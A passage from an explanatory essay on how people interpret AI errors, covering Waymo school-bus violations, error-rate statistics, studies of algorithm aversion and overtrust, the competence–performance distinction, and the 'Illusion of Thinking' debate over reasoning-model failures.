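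If the reports are accurate, the update did not eliminate the problem. But a larger number of incidents after the update does not show that it made the cars worse. Waymo finished the update on November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The faulty software had been in use for only about three months before that, a shorter period than the one after the update. Waymo's claim about citations is also limited evidence of improvement, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

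These errors occurred in ordinary use, so they are more worrying than a failure that only an expert attacker can produce. Yet they barely affect Waymo's safety statistics. The January 12 incident did not add to the crash rate because it caused no crash. A car could pass every stopped school bus it met and keep an excellent injury record as long as no child stepped out in front of it.

### Why striking cases give no error rate

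An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one. A collection of cases gives only a count of errors, and often an incomplete one. For example, videos of 23 violations by Waymo's cars in Austin don't show how many stopped buses the cars met. The failure rate would be 10 percent if they had met 230 and 0.1 percent if they had met 23,000.

The number of recorded errors also depends on how people look for them. The Austin district caught the violations because its buses carry cameras. A city without cameras might record none, even if cars there passed buses just as often. People share a chatbot's absurd answer but not the hundreds of sensible ones before it, and a researcher who searches for failures keeps going until they find one. Records like these can show that an error exists, and sometimes why it happens, but not how common it is.

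Even a complete count of crashes can mislead if it defines a crash broadly. Infobae reports, citing federal records, that Waymo's vehicles were in 797 crashes in six months. Those records count any contact with another vehicle, a person or property as a crash. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. The total therefore can't be compared with the number of crashes human drivers report to the police.

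The bus cameras could provide a proper rate if the district also counted the vehicles that stopped. It could then calculate, for Waymo and for human drivers at the same stops:

violation rate = vehicles that passed illegally / all vehicles required to stop

A system with no recorded errors may still have a low failure rate. If it fails with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when p is 3/n. So if a car stopped correctly for 300 buses in a row, we could be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate was below about 1 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 buses without a failure.

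The same calculation applies to crashes. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in either Atlanta or Los Angeles, but the Los Angeles record is stronger evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. In Atlanta, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes. A fleet no safer than people would have roughly a 15 percent chance of having none. In Los Angeles, its cars had driven 67 million miles, over which human drivers would be expected to have about ten, so the chance that such a fleet would have none is below 1 in 10,000.

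These calculations assume that future conditions resemble past ones, which an opponent can prevent. A million ordinary games without an encircled group would show that the error is very rare in such games, but they would be almost no help in predicting the next game against someone who has learned to cause the error.

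## How people judge a machine's mistakes

Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word may decide not to trust it with a contract. They are inferring its general ability from one error, and they may be right or wrong. They may also be more annoyed than if a colleague had made the same mistake. That is a harsher judgment of the same error, and whether it is fair doesn't depend on the chatbot's ability.

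Anger at a machine's mistake and doubt about its reliability can each occur without the other. For example, a passenger may accept that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers and still be angrier about a crash that a Waymo car causes than about one that a human driver causes.

### What one easy error implies

When a person gets an easy question wrong, it is usually reasonable to infer that they are incompetent. Suppose an employer thinks an applicant is equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and that competent people fail a certain easy question 1 percent of the time while incompetent people fail it 30 percent of the time. Among 1,000 applicants of each kind, 10 competent and 300 incompetent ones would fail. An applicant who fails therefore has a 10 in 310 chance of being competent, or about 3 percent.

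Suppose a user thinks a machine is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that strong machines fail the question 5 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent. Among 1,000 machines of each kind, 50 strong and 100 weak ones would fail. After one failure, the machine still has a one in three chance (50 of 150) of being strong.

Bayes' rule expresses both calculations in terms of odds:

odds after a failure = odds before × (failure rate if able / failure rate if not)

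The ratio in brackets is 1/30 for the person and 1/2 for the machine. If failures on different questions are independent, each further failure multiplies the odds by the same ratio.

| | Chance that the person is competent | Chance that the machine is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| After one success | 59% | 51% |
| After one failure | 3% | 33% |
| After two failures | 0.1% | 20% |
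| After five failures | practically 0% | 3% |

The machine has to fail five easy questions in a row before the user should doubt it as much as the employer doubts the applicant after one failure.

These failure rates are invented. If weak machines failed the question thirty times as often as strong ones, one failure would be as informative about a machine as about a person. Somebody has to measure the real rates, because they can't be inferred from how easy the question looks. Epoch AI found that models that score better on difficult science also tend to do better at everyday reasoning, so errors on easy questions do carry some information about real models.

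A failure can also matter to a user even if it reveals little about general ability. In the example, the strong machine fails the easy question five times as often as a competent person. Someone who needs that job done has good reason to look for another tool.

People learn what a foolish mistake implies from their experience with other people. Schneier and Sanders note that humans rarely make seemingly random, incomprehensible mistakes, and that such mistakes often indicate a more serious problem. For example, a colleague who suddenly can't count to three may be ill. Researchers can make the same inference when they test AI, which contributes to anthropocentric bias.

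### How people generalise from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured what people infer from a single answer. They use the term "human generalization function" for the way people's beliefs about one question depend on a model's answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these examples, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

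Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would, and used more of those in the survey. On 492 new pairs, BERT distinguished those that changed people's estimates from those that did not with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People's inferences are therefore fairly predictable from the text of the questions.

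BERT's predictions also suggest that people learn more from failures. For 10,000 random pairs, it gave an average chance of 46 percent that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer, and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, people who saw a model answer a basic question about colour correctly were unlikely to change their estimate for a complex chemistry question, but they were more likely to change it if the model got the colour question wrong. The table above shows that this is a sensible way to judge a person.

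Studies of older automated systems found similar reactions. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a process using software that identified faults, and the software's failures affected their trust more than its correct recommendations did. In two other experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid that made errors on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult ones for others. The errors on easy trials undermined trust in the aid.

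### Expecting human difficulties

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose an explanation they call human projection, in which people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for machines. If so, failing an easy task should lower people's opinion of a machine more than failing a hard one, and succeeding at a hard task should raise it more than succeeding at an easy one.

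Researchers took 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and defined each question's difficulty as the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for people. But it got roughly a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, which no human test-taker did.

The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict a random person's. Accurate predictions earned a small bonus.

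| | Predicted on the easiest questions | Predicted on the hardest questions | Average prediction | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% | 80% | 82% |
| Random person | about 85% | about 30% | 64% | 67% |

People's average prediction of ChatGPT's score was close to its actual score, but they overestimated its performance on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

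In the next part, participants estimated the chance of success on a hard question, saw a result on another question, and estimated again. The published slopes imply that a success by ChatGPT raised estimates by about 13 points more when the share of human test-takers who had failed the question was 80 percentage points higher. A failure on an easy question lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. So people held easy mistakes against ChatGPT, but they gave it more credit for hard successes. When participants were judging people instead, the extra drop after an easy failure was roughly twice as large, though that figure comes from only 114 participants.

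These people may have reasoned sensibly. Their assumption was wrong for this model and this test, but nobody had told them so. Zhou and colleagues found that language models generally become less accurate as tasks get harder for people, so human difficulty is a reasonable first guess at how hard a task will be for a model. Dreyfuss and Raux also suggest that projection can result from limited information rather than from a simple bias.

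Errors that people find strange have a stronger effect. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. The researchers paired real conversations in which parents had rated the two answers equally useless but had rated one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food.

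One group of 451 current or expecting parents saw a chatbot called Dewey make reasonable errors, and another group of 454 saw it make unreasonable ones. Trust fell 75 percent more in the second group. When offered a link to either Dewey or some parenting articles, 49 percent of the first group chose Dewey, compared with 39 percent of the second. Only about 15 people in the first group (3.3 percent) and 6 in the second (1.3 percent) went on to use it.

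Dreyfuss and Raux regard the extra loss of trust as a mistake, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. But the participants saw only its failures. The comparison shows that people infer more about a chatbot from a strange error than from an understandable one. Testing whether chatbots that make strange errors are actually worse would require comparing many chatbots.

### Trusting a machine too much

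Success on a hard task can mislead people as much as failure on an easy one. In the employer's case, suppose that competent people solve a hard problem half the time and incompetent people solve it 1 percent of the time. An applicant who solves it has a 98 percent chance of being competent and will fail the easy question about once in 64 tries. Even a machine known to be strong fails the easy question once in 20 tries. Someone who trusts the machine as they would trust the applicant will get about three times as many errors on easy questions as they expect.

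Vafa and colleagues give examples from Llama-2 70B, a Meta model. It correctly calculated a quantity from economics but got a short sum wrong. It correctly answered a question about what David Hume thought morality was based on, but when asked which of two people had done something clearly wrong, it failed to choose the one who had stabbed somebody. People who saw the correct answers became more confident that the model would get the other questions right. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures are.

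A more capable model can produce more errors in use if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of the three types. They notice that the first model can do only arithmetic, so they give it just those 100 questions and get no errors. Because the second model succeeds at multivariable calculus, they assume it can also do the single-variable kind, give it all 300 questions and get 100 wrong answers.

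To check whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight models' answers with the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. They scored each model for users with different levels of caution. For a user who relies on a model only when at least 99 percent sure of its answer, the score counts an error 99 times as much as a correct answer. A higher score means people's beliefs fit the model's actual answers better.

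| | Relies on it above 50% confidence | Above 90% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for the least cautious users and worst for the most cautious. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, but the last column shows only a small difference. At that level of caution, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. For both GPT-4 and Alpaca, people would have given those answers a little over a 60 percent chance of being right. The score also adjusts for how many errors each model made, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 would do more harm overall. The results suggest that people struggle to tell where any of these models will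 fail, but are weaker evidence that they struggle more with GPT-4.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience corrects overtrust. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a person or an AI, and saw each time whether the answer was right. Easy questions were marked blue and hard ones green. People succeeded on 78 percent of the easy questions and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 percent of both. The best policy was therefore to give easy questions to people and hard ones to the AI. After the 60 choices, participants settled on a final policy for ten questions of each colour.

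The researchers predicted that projection would lead people to use the AI for everything or for nothing. Someone who believes in a single scale of ability and sees the AI beat people at hard questions will conclude that it also beats them at easy ones. The researchers expected this to happen more if the AI seemed human, so they showed some participants an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and showed others a plain "black box."

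After 60 rounds, 34 percent of participants with the humanlike AI chose it for all the questions, compared with 15 percent of those with the black box. The best policy was the choice of 55 percent of the humanlike group and 73 percent of the black-box group. The groups had only 59 and 58 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that making a chatbot seem human encourages people to expect it to have the same strengths and weaknesses as a person.

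In this experiment, trusting the AI too much was a less serious mistake than trusting it too little. The best policy would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything and 10.1 from using people for everything. The comparison would be different if an error on an easy question were dangerous, or if people answered those questions almost perfectly.

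Two other studies suggest that people also overtrust AI outside mathematics. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared easy and difficult versions of twelve kinds of everyday task. It reports that people overestimate how much effort AI saves on simple tasks, such as naming the colour produced by mixing white and black. This finding does not concern the accuracy of AI's answers. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. These problems had no single right answer, but the participants evidently expected the model to behave more like a person than it did.

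Engineers call it "misuse" when people rely on automation when it is unsuitable, and "disuse" when they reject it when it would help. Both happened long before language models. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on automated navigation while the ship strayed off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have improved production. The consultants who accepted GPT-4's bad advice in the experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues are a more recent example of misuse.

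### Harsher penalties for machines

People can read too much into a machine's error without judging machines more harshly than people. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested directly whether people judge machines more harshly. They give the example of a driver who changes route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Few people would stop trusting their own judgement after that, but many would lose confidence in a satnav that made the same mistake.

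In the first of five studies, 361 participants played a business school's admissions officer. They received information about real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and had to predict how well each had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. Before the main task, the participants were randomly divided into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and saw how accurate they were, another saw 15 of the model's predictions, a third did both, and the last did neither.

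All participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each prediction close enough to the truth. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies. Yet across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it do better than the human.

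People's overconfidence in themselves can't fully explain this, because participants in one study chose between the model and another person. A better explanation is that people expected the model to be nearly perfect and were disappointed when it made errors, whereas they already knew that humans make poor predictions. People who expected too much can reasonably lose some confidence in the model, but choosing the forecaster they have just seen do worse is much harder to defend when they are paid only for accuracy.

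Other experiments have found the opposite effect, called algorithm appreciation, in which people sometimes give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain both results, since it makes people too pessimistic after some observations and too optimistic after others. Dietvorst and colleagues' results are also consistent with this, because the aversion grew when people saw the algorithm err. The aversion may also be easy to reduce. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

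These experiments measured whether people would use a machine, not whether they thought it had done wrong. César Hidalgo and his team studied moral judgement in dozens of experiments with thousands of Americans. Participants read about an accident or decision and learned that either a person or a machine was responsible. In one scenario, an excavator accidentally dug up a grave, and in another, a tsunami warning system failed to alert a coastal town.

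Hidalgo reports in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* that people were less forgiving of machines in accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt. The team then built a statistical model of how wrong an action seemed. Wrongness depended almost entirely on the harm done when a machine acted, but on harm multiplied by perceived intention when a person did. A person who caused a harmful accident therefore received a low wrongness score if the harm seemed unintended.

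The difference between how harshly people judge machines and humans should therefore be largest for accidents and smaller for deliberate acts, where perceived intention makes a human's act seem more wrong, so it is not a fixed penalty for every machine. The results come from imaginary scenarios, though, and judging an act morally wrong does not show what a person would do about it. It is also unclear how else people could judge a machine, since excusing every harm it did not intend would mean excusing nearly all of them.

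People don't always blame a machine more than a human. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published experiments in which participants judged hypothetical cases where a person and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, participants mainly blamed the one that erred. When both had, they blamed the machine less than the human.

A machine's failure may make people angrier than a person's would, even if they blame the machine less. Om Malik, a technology writer, cites research in which customers were angrier when self-service machines failed than when employees did. Empathy softened their anger at employees but not at machines. He also cites a study that found blame and forgiveness apply more to people than to machines, because machines lack intentions. These findings are compatible, since someone can be furious with a ticket machine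 and refuse to use it again without believing it did anything morally wrong.

### Why people share stupid answers

Many people know of AI's foolish errors mainly through jokes about them. In 2024, an AI search tool recommended eating at least one small rock a day, based on an article in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. It also recommended glue to stop cheese sliding off pizza, based on a joke on Reddit. In *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, Sarkar (2025) asks what people are doing when they share answers like these.

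Sarkar argues that people who ask an AI system absurd questions want something funny to show others, not information. Someone who asks how many rocks to eat already knows the right answer and would be disappointed to get it. He calls the stupid answer "correct" in a social sense because it is what the user hoped for. The joke also depends on an imaginary user who might believe the answer. Everyone who shares it can picture this naive person while showing that they are not so easily fooled.

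The jokes also give people something to talk about at parties, attract attention on social media and bring readers to news sites. Sarkar doesn't object to these uses, but he is concerned about researchers who use the same examples to justify their work, since mixing jokes with genuine failures can make the genuine ones seem less serious.

His essay is an interpretation, not a survey, so its claims about people's motives are conjecture. He also acknowledges that a wrong answer can mislead someone if it is less obviously absurd. A question that became popular as a joke can still be useful in a test if researchers repeat it and count the successes as well as the failures.

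However, selective sharing makes the jokes poor evidence. Suppose 100 people independently ask a machine the easy question from the earlier example. The chance that at least one gets a wrong answer is 99.4 percent if the machine is strong and almost 100 percent if it is weak. Someone who sees a screenshot of one wrong answer should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that the machine is strong only from 50 percent to 49.9 percent. A user who asked the question once and got a wrong answer should lower it to 33 percent.

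Sarkar gives an example of how a joke can turn into an argument: "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!" He thinks most people can enjoy such jokes without misjudging the technology. The parenting experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since seeing a few strange answers made people less willing to use a chatbot that usually worked well. But those parents were judging a tool for their own use, and they may have taken its mistakes more seriously than they would a joke.

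### When stricter treatment is reasonable

Holding a machine to a higher standard is a bias only if nothing about its errors justifies it. One possible justification is that machines often give no sign of doubt. Suppose a person and a machine each answer 100 questions. The person gets 10 wrong but says "I'm not sure" about 6 of those, so a colleague can check them. The machine gets 5 wrong but sounds certain every time. The person leaves 4 errors that nobody has reason to check, and the machine leaves 5, so the machine's user may end up with more undetected errors even though the machine made half as many. In the Dutch word puzzles, too, many of the best person's errors were blanks, which made them easier to notice than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

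Another justification is that copies of a machine repeat its errors. Suppose every doctor in a region independently misses 10 percent of fractures. If two doctors look at every X-ray, both miss the fracture only 1 percent of the time. But if a detector always misses the same 10 percent, a second hospital running a copy of it will catch none of those fractures. Malik argues that a person's coding mistake is usually local, but a model that has learned something wrong can repeat it in every program it works on. Waymo's school bus fault was also in thousands of cars at once.

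Shared software also lets a company correct an entire fleet with one update, whereas a driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. How much this advantage matters depends on whether the update works.

Errors that nobody can foresee also justify more caution, because people can't prepare for them. Schneier and Sanders point out that a business needs to know both that a model understands what makes a product profitable and that it won't forget what money is. They add that organisations don't usually put people who make incomprehensible mistakes in charge of decisions, so restricting a machine for such mistakes is consistent with how people treat each other.

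These reasons don't justify the choices participants made in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. The statistical model made predictions for one participant at a time, and its errors were ordinary for a task where everyone makes them. Participants who had watched both forecasters could compare the size of their errors. Only accuracy affected participants' pay, so rejecting the better forecaster cost them money without protecting them from anything.

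A hospital may have good reason to demand a lower error rate from a detector than from its doctors if the detector's errors are harder to catch. But it would be wrong to conclude from one absurd miss that the detector is generally useless.

Developers could also try to make machines' errors easier to anticipate. Schneier and Sanders suggest penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily during training, and Dreyfuss and Raux propose taking account of what people find easy or hard. This would make users' expectations more accurate. But people notice a foolish error because they know the right answer, so if training replaced foolish errors with an equal number of humanlike ones, fewer users would be able to spot the mistakes.

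## What a foolish error shows about ability

A student can fail an exam because of nerves despite knowing the subject, or pass by cheating without knowing any of it. Psychologists and linguists therefore distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular test under particular conditions. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

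The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in the 1960s. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected it, though it has long helped those who study babies and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows, which they only had to watch. The babies stared longer at an object that floated than at one that rested on a surface, which suggests they knew that things fall.

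Removing an obstacle can also give evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but the only obstacle might be their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so he probably did lack the ability. A machine's foolish error alone doesn't show whether its case is like the dropped toy or like Nim's failure.

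### Giving people and machines the same test

Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer, one of which is to give the machine human limits. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image-recognition network gives a completely different answer. The network receives every pixel, while people see the photograph through imperfect eyes. In one study, researchers looked for alterations that still fooled networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. To make those networks classify a cat as a dog, the alteration had to add doglike features, and people who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

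Another way is to test people under the machine's limits. Some networks label a pattern of meaningless bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle. These networks can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't answer "some black and white bars". People who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the networks' seemingly absurd labels more often than chance would predict.

People and networks sometimes need different versions of a test. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops suddenly. Networks' accuracy dropped just as suddenly when researchers used pieces selected for the networks. An earlier group had tested networks on pieces selected in experiments on people. Accuracy seemed to fall gradually, and the group took this as a sign that networks see in a fundamentally different way. Funke, Borowski and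 colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn more generally that using people as the reference point can bias how researchers interpret results.

These studies show that a machine's error can look much stranger than it is if the machine took a different test than people did. They don't show that people and networks see alike. The two need different pieces, and agreement above chance can still be far from complete.

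### Two ways to underrate a machine

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the distinction to language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They define competence as a system's capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, which doesn't assume human-like knowledge. They note that researchers readily question whether a model's good performance shows competence, but seldom whether its bad performance shows a lack of it. Unless there is a good reason for this asymmetry, they regard it as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which takes two forms.

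One mistake is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something unrelated may have caused it. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of obstacle that can cause such failures.

A test may require a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. To check whether a model can distinguish the correct "every child has studied" from the incorrect "every child have studied", a researcher can ask it which sentence is better. The model then has to interpret the question and judge the grammar explicitly. Alternatively, the researcher can measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, although both concern the same point of grammar.

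The model may also be unable to do enough computation before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process a question repeatedly before it writes anything. It had to complete a sentence about somebody who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of processing, the model favoured "jars". After more rounds with the same weights, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

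Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks on addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The networks developed a general method, but answers they had memorised kept interfering with it until further training removed them. During that period, a test would have underestimated what the networks had learned.

The other form of bias is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by how general it is, not by how closely it resembles a human one. Suppose one program stores the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, which takes a million entries, and another has learned a procedure that works for numbers of any length. The first can't add 1,000 and 1,000, so it is reasonable to say it hasn't learned addition. The second has learned addition even if no person has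 ever used its procedure.

Low error consistency, where a machine and people fail on different items, suggests that they use different methods, but not that the machine's method is worse. An unfamiliar method is still a good reason to test more widely. In The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions often did. This method is unreliable because it would fail wherever doctors used rulers differently, not because dermatologists don't use it.

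### The people in the comparison

Comparisons can also be unfair because they assume too much about people. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Researchers have made this mistake with chimpanzees, for example by testing children on a familiar adult's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen.

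Buckner thinks critics make a similar mistake when they say that networks need far more examples than people. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes takes in at least 6,000, and the brain may replay the experience during sleep. Buckner suggests that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count than one. That is probably too generous, because thousands of views of one toy teach much less than views of thousands of different toys. Still, the size of the gap between networks and people depends on how researchers count examples.

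Buckner also warns against tests of "real" learning or "genuine" intelligence whose standards rise whenever a machine passes. One group of critics said that real learning requires being able to formally justify what one has learned. Buckner points out that, by that standard, children do not really learn to walk or talk.

An AI system's foolish errors are better judged against people's actual error rates on simple work than against an ideal person. In 2003, Elizabeth Flynn, Kenneth Barker and Brian Carnahan published a study of 50 American pharmacies in which observers checked 4,481 prescriptions. They found 77 errors, a rate of 1.7 percent, and five of the errors were clinically important. HEART, a method that Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s for estimating human error, gives a typical error rate of 2 percent for a quick, well-practised routine task and 9 percent for a fairly simple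 task done with little attention. For a thoroughly familiar task done by a well-trained, motivated person with time to correct mistakes, it gives 0.04 percent. Safety engineers adjust these reference values for conditions such as time pressure.

BLiMP is a test of choosing which of two nearly identical English sentences is acceptable. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reports that individual people chose the expected sentence an estimated 88.6 percent of the time. Some of their other answers may reflect real disagreement about the sentences rather than lapses.

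A strict scoring rule makes such rates look much worse. If a test gave credit only for filling 16 prescriptions in a row without an error, someone who gets 98.3 percent of prescriptions right would pass only 76 percent of the time. Nobody would conclude from the failures that this person couldn't fill a prescription.

People have lapses too, but that doesn't excuse every foolish error a model makes. A person who gets a prescription wrong will probably get it right the next time. Repeating the question is the simplest way to tell whether a model's error is a similar lapse or a persistent failure, which needs another explanation.

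### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are...", "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Choosing both verbs correctly requires keeping track of two subjects at once. Chomsky and many other linguists regard the ability to put clauses inside clauses as central to human language, so Lakretz and colleagues tested whether language models have it.

Researchers found that GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, handled short nested sentences almost perfectly. When they added a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet", its accuracy fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and below what people had achieved. They concluded that models of this type have a fundamental limit and don't capture a core part of human linguistic ability.

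Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions, examples and feedback on their answers, while the models had received only the sentences. He gave another model, Chinchilla, several example sentences before each question. According to Millière, Chinchilla then did better than people even on the hardest sentences in the original study. Without examples, GPT-3 had also done no better than guessing, though it was much larger than GPT-2-XL, so size alone doesn't explain Chinchilla's success.

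Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results and found that, even after training, people seemed to answer near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. Comparing untrained people with untrained models might therefore have shown little difference.

The examples could have shown Chinchilla which of its abilities the task required, but a handful of sentences could hardly have taught it English grammar from nothing. The people also knew English before the experiment and still needed practice. After the correction, the reported failure on these sentences disappeared. The result doesn't show that models process grammar as people do, and Millière cautions that a high score doesn't establish competence by itself.

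### "The Illusion of Thinking"

A 2025 dispute over reasoning models had a less clear outcome. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on four kinds of puzzle, making each harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

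The reasoning models outperformed ordinary models on medium-difficulty puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, though they were well below their output length limit. Including the correct procedure in the prompt did not help them with the Tower of Hanoi. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

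The best-known reply was a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen, who listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen objected that the models had to write out every move, and that for large towers the full list would exceed their maximum output length. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so a score of zero on those versions doesn't measure a model's ability.

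Lawsen's comment also reported a different test, in which several models were asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs and succeeded using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen later said that the comment had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but its objections can be checked separately.

We can check the objection about length with simple arithmetic. Suppose each move takes ten tokens to write and a model can write at most 64,000 tokens, the limit for some models in the Apple study. The last column shows how often a model would get the whole list right if it got each move right 99.9 percent of the time.

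| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% |

A list for 15 discs can't fit within the limit, so failing to produce one isn't evidence of how well a model reasons. But Gary Marcus noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer than 80 percent of the seven-disc puzzles and almost none of the eight-disc ones. A list for eight discs takes up only about 4 percent of the limit, so although the model also needs space to reason, a lack of space doesn't convincingly explain those eight-disc failures.

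The last column suggests that long lists may also fail because of a small, steady chance of error per move, without any sudden loss of ability. People would also make slips in a list of 1,023 moves, and the Apple researchers did not test any people. But a steady error rate can't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it failed a river crossing with three pairs that can be solved in 11, usually after about four valid moves. The Apple researchers suggested that such crossings may be rarer in training data, which fits the evidence that models do better on common versions of a task.

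Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long, and the models still struggled at around eight discs. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but the number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty. If the boat holds four, for example, one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time.

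The failures on impossible crossings and on lists that were too long therefore no longer count as evidence, but the failures at around eight discs and with three pairs still do. These models could describe the right procedure and write a program for it, but could not carry it out reliably by hand for a few hundred steps. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on whether reasoning includes accurate execution. The program is enough for a user who can run it, but someone who wants a model to follow a long checklist without supervision needs it to carry out the steps accurately. The models date from 2025, so their limits shouldn't be applied to current ones.

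### The argument from strange intelligence

The debate so far concerns particular abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that a foolish error by itself shows very little about a system's intelligence as a whole, even if the system really lacks the ability in question.

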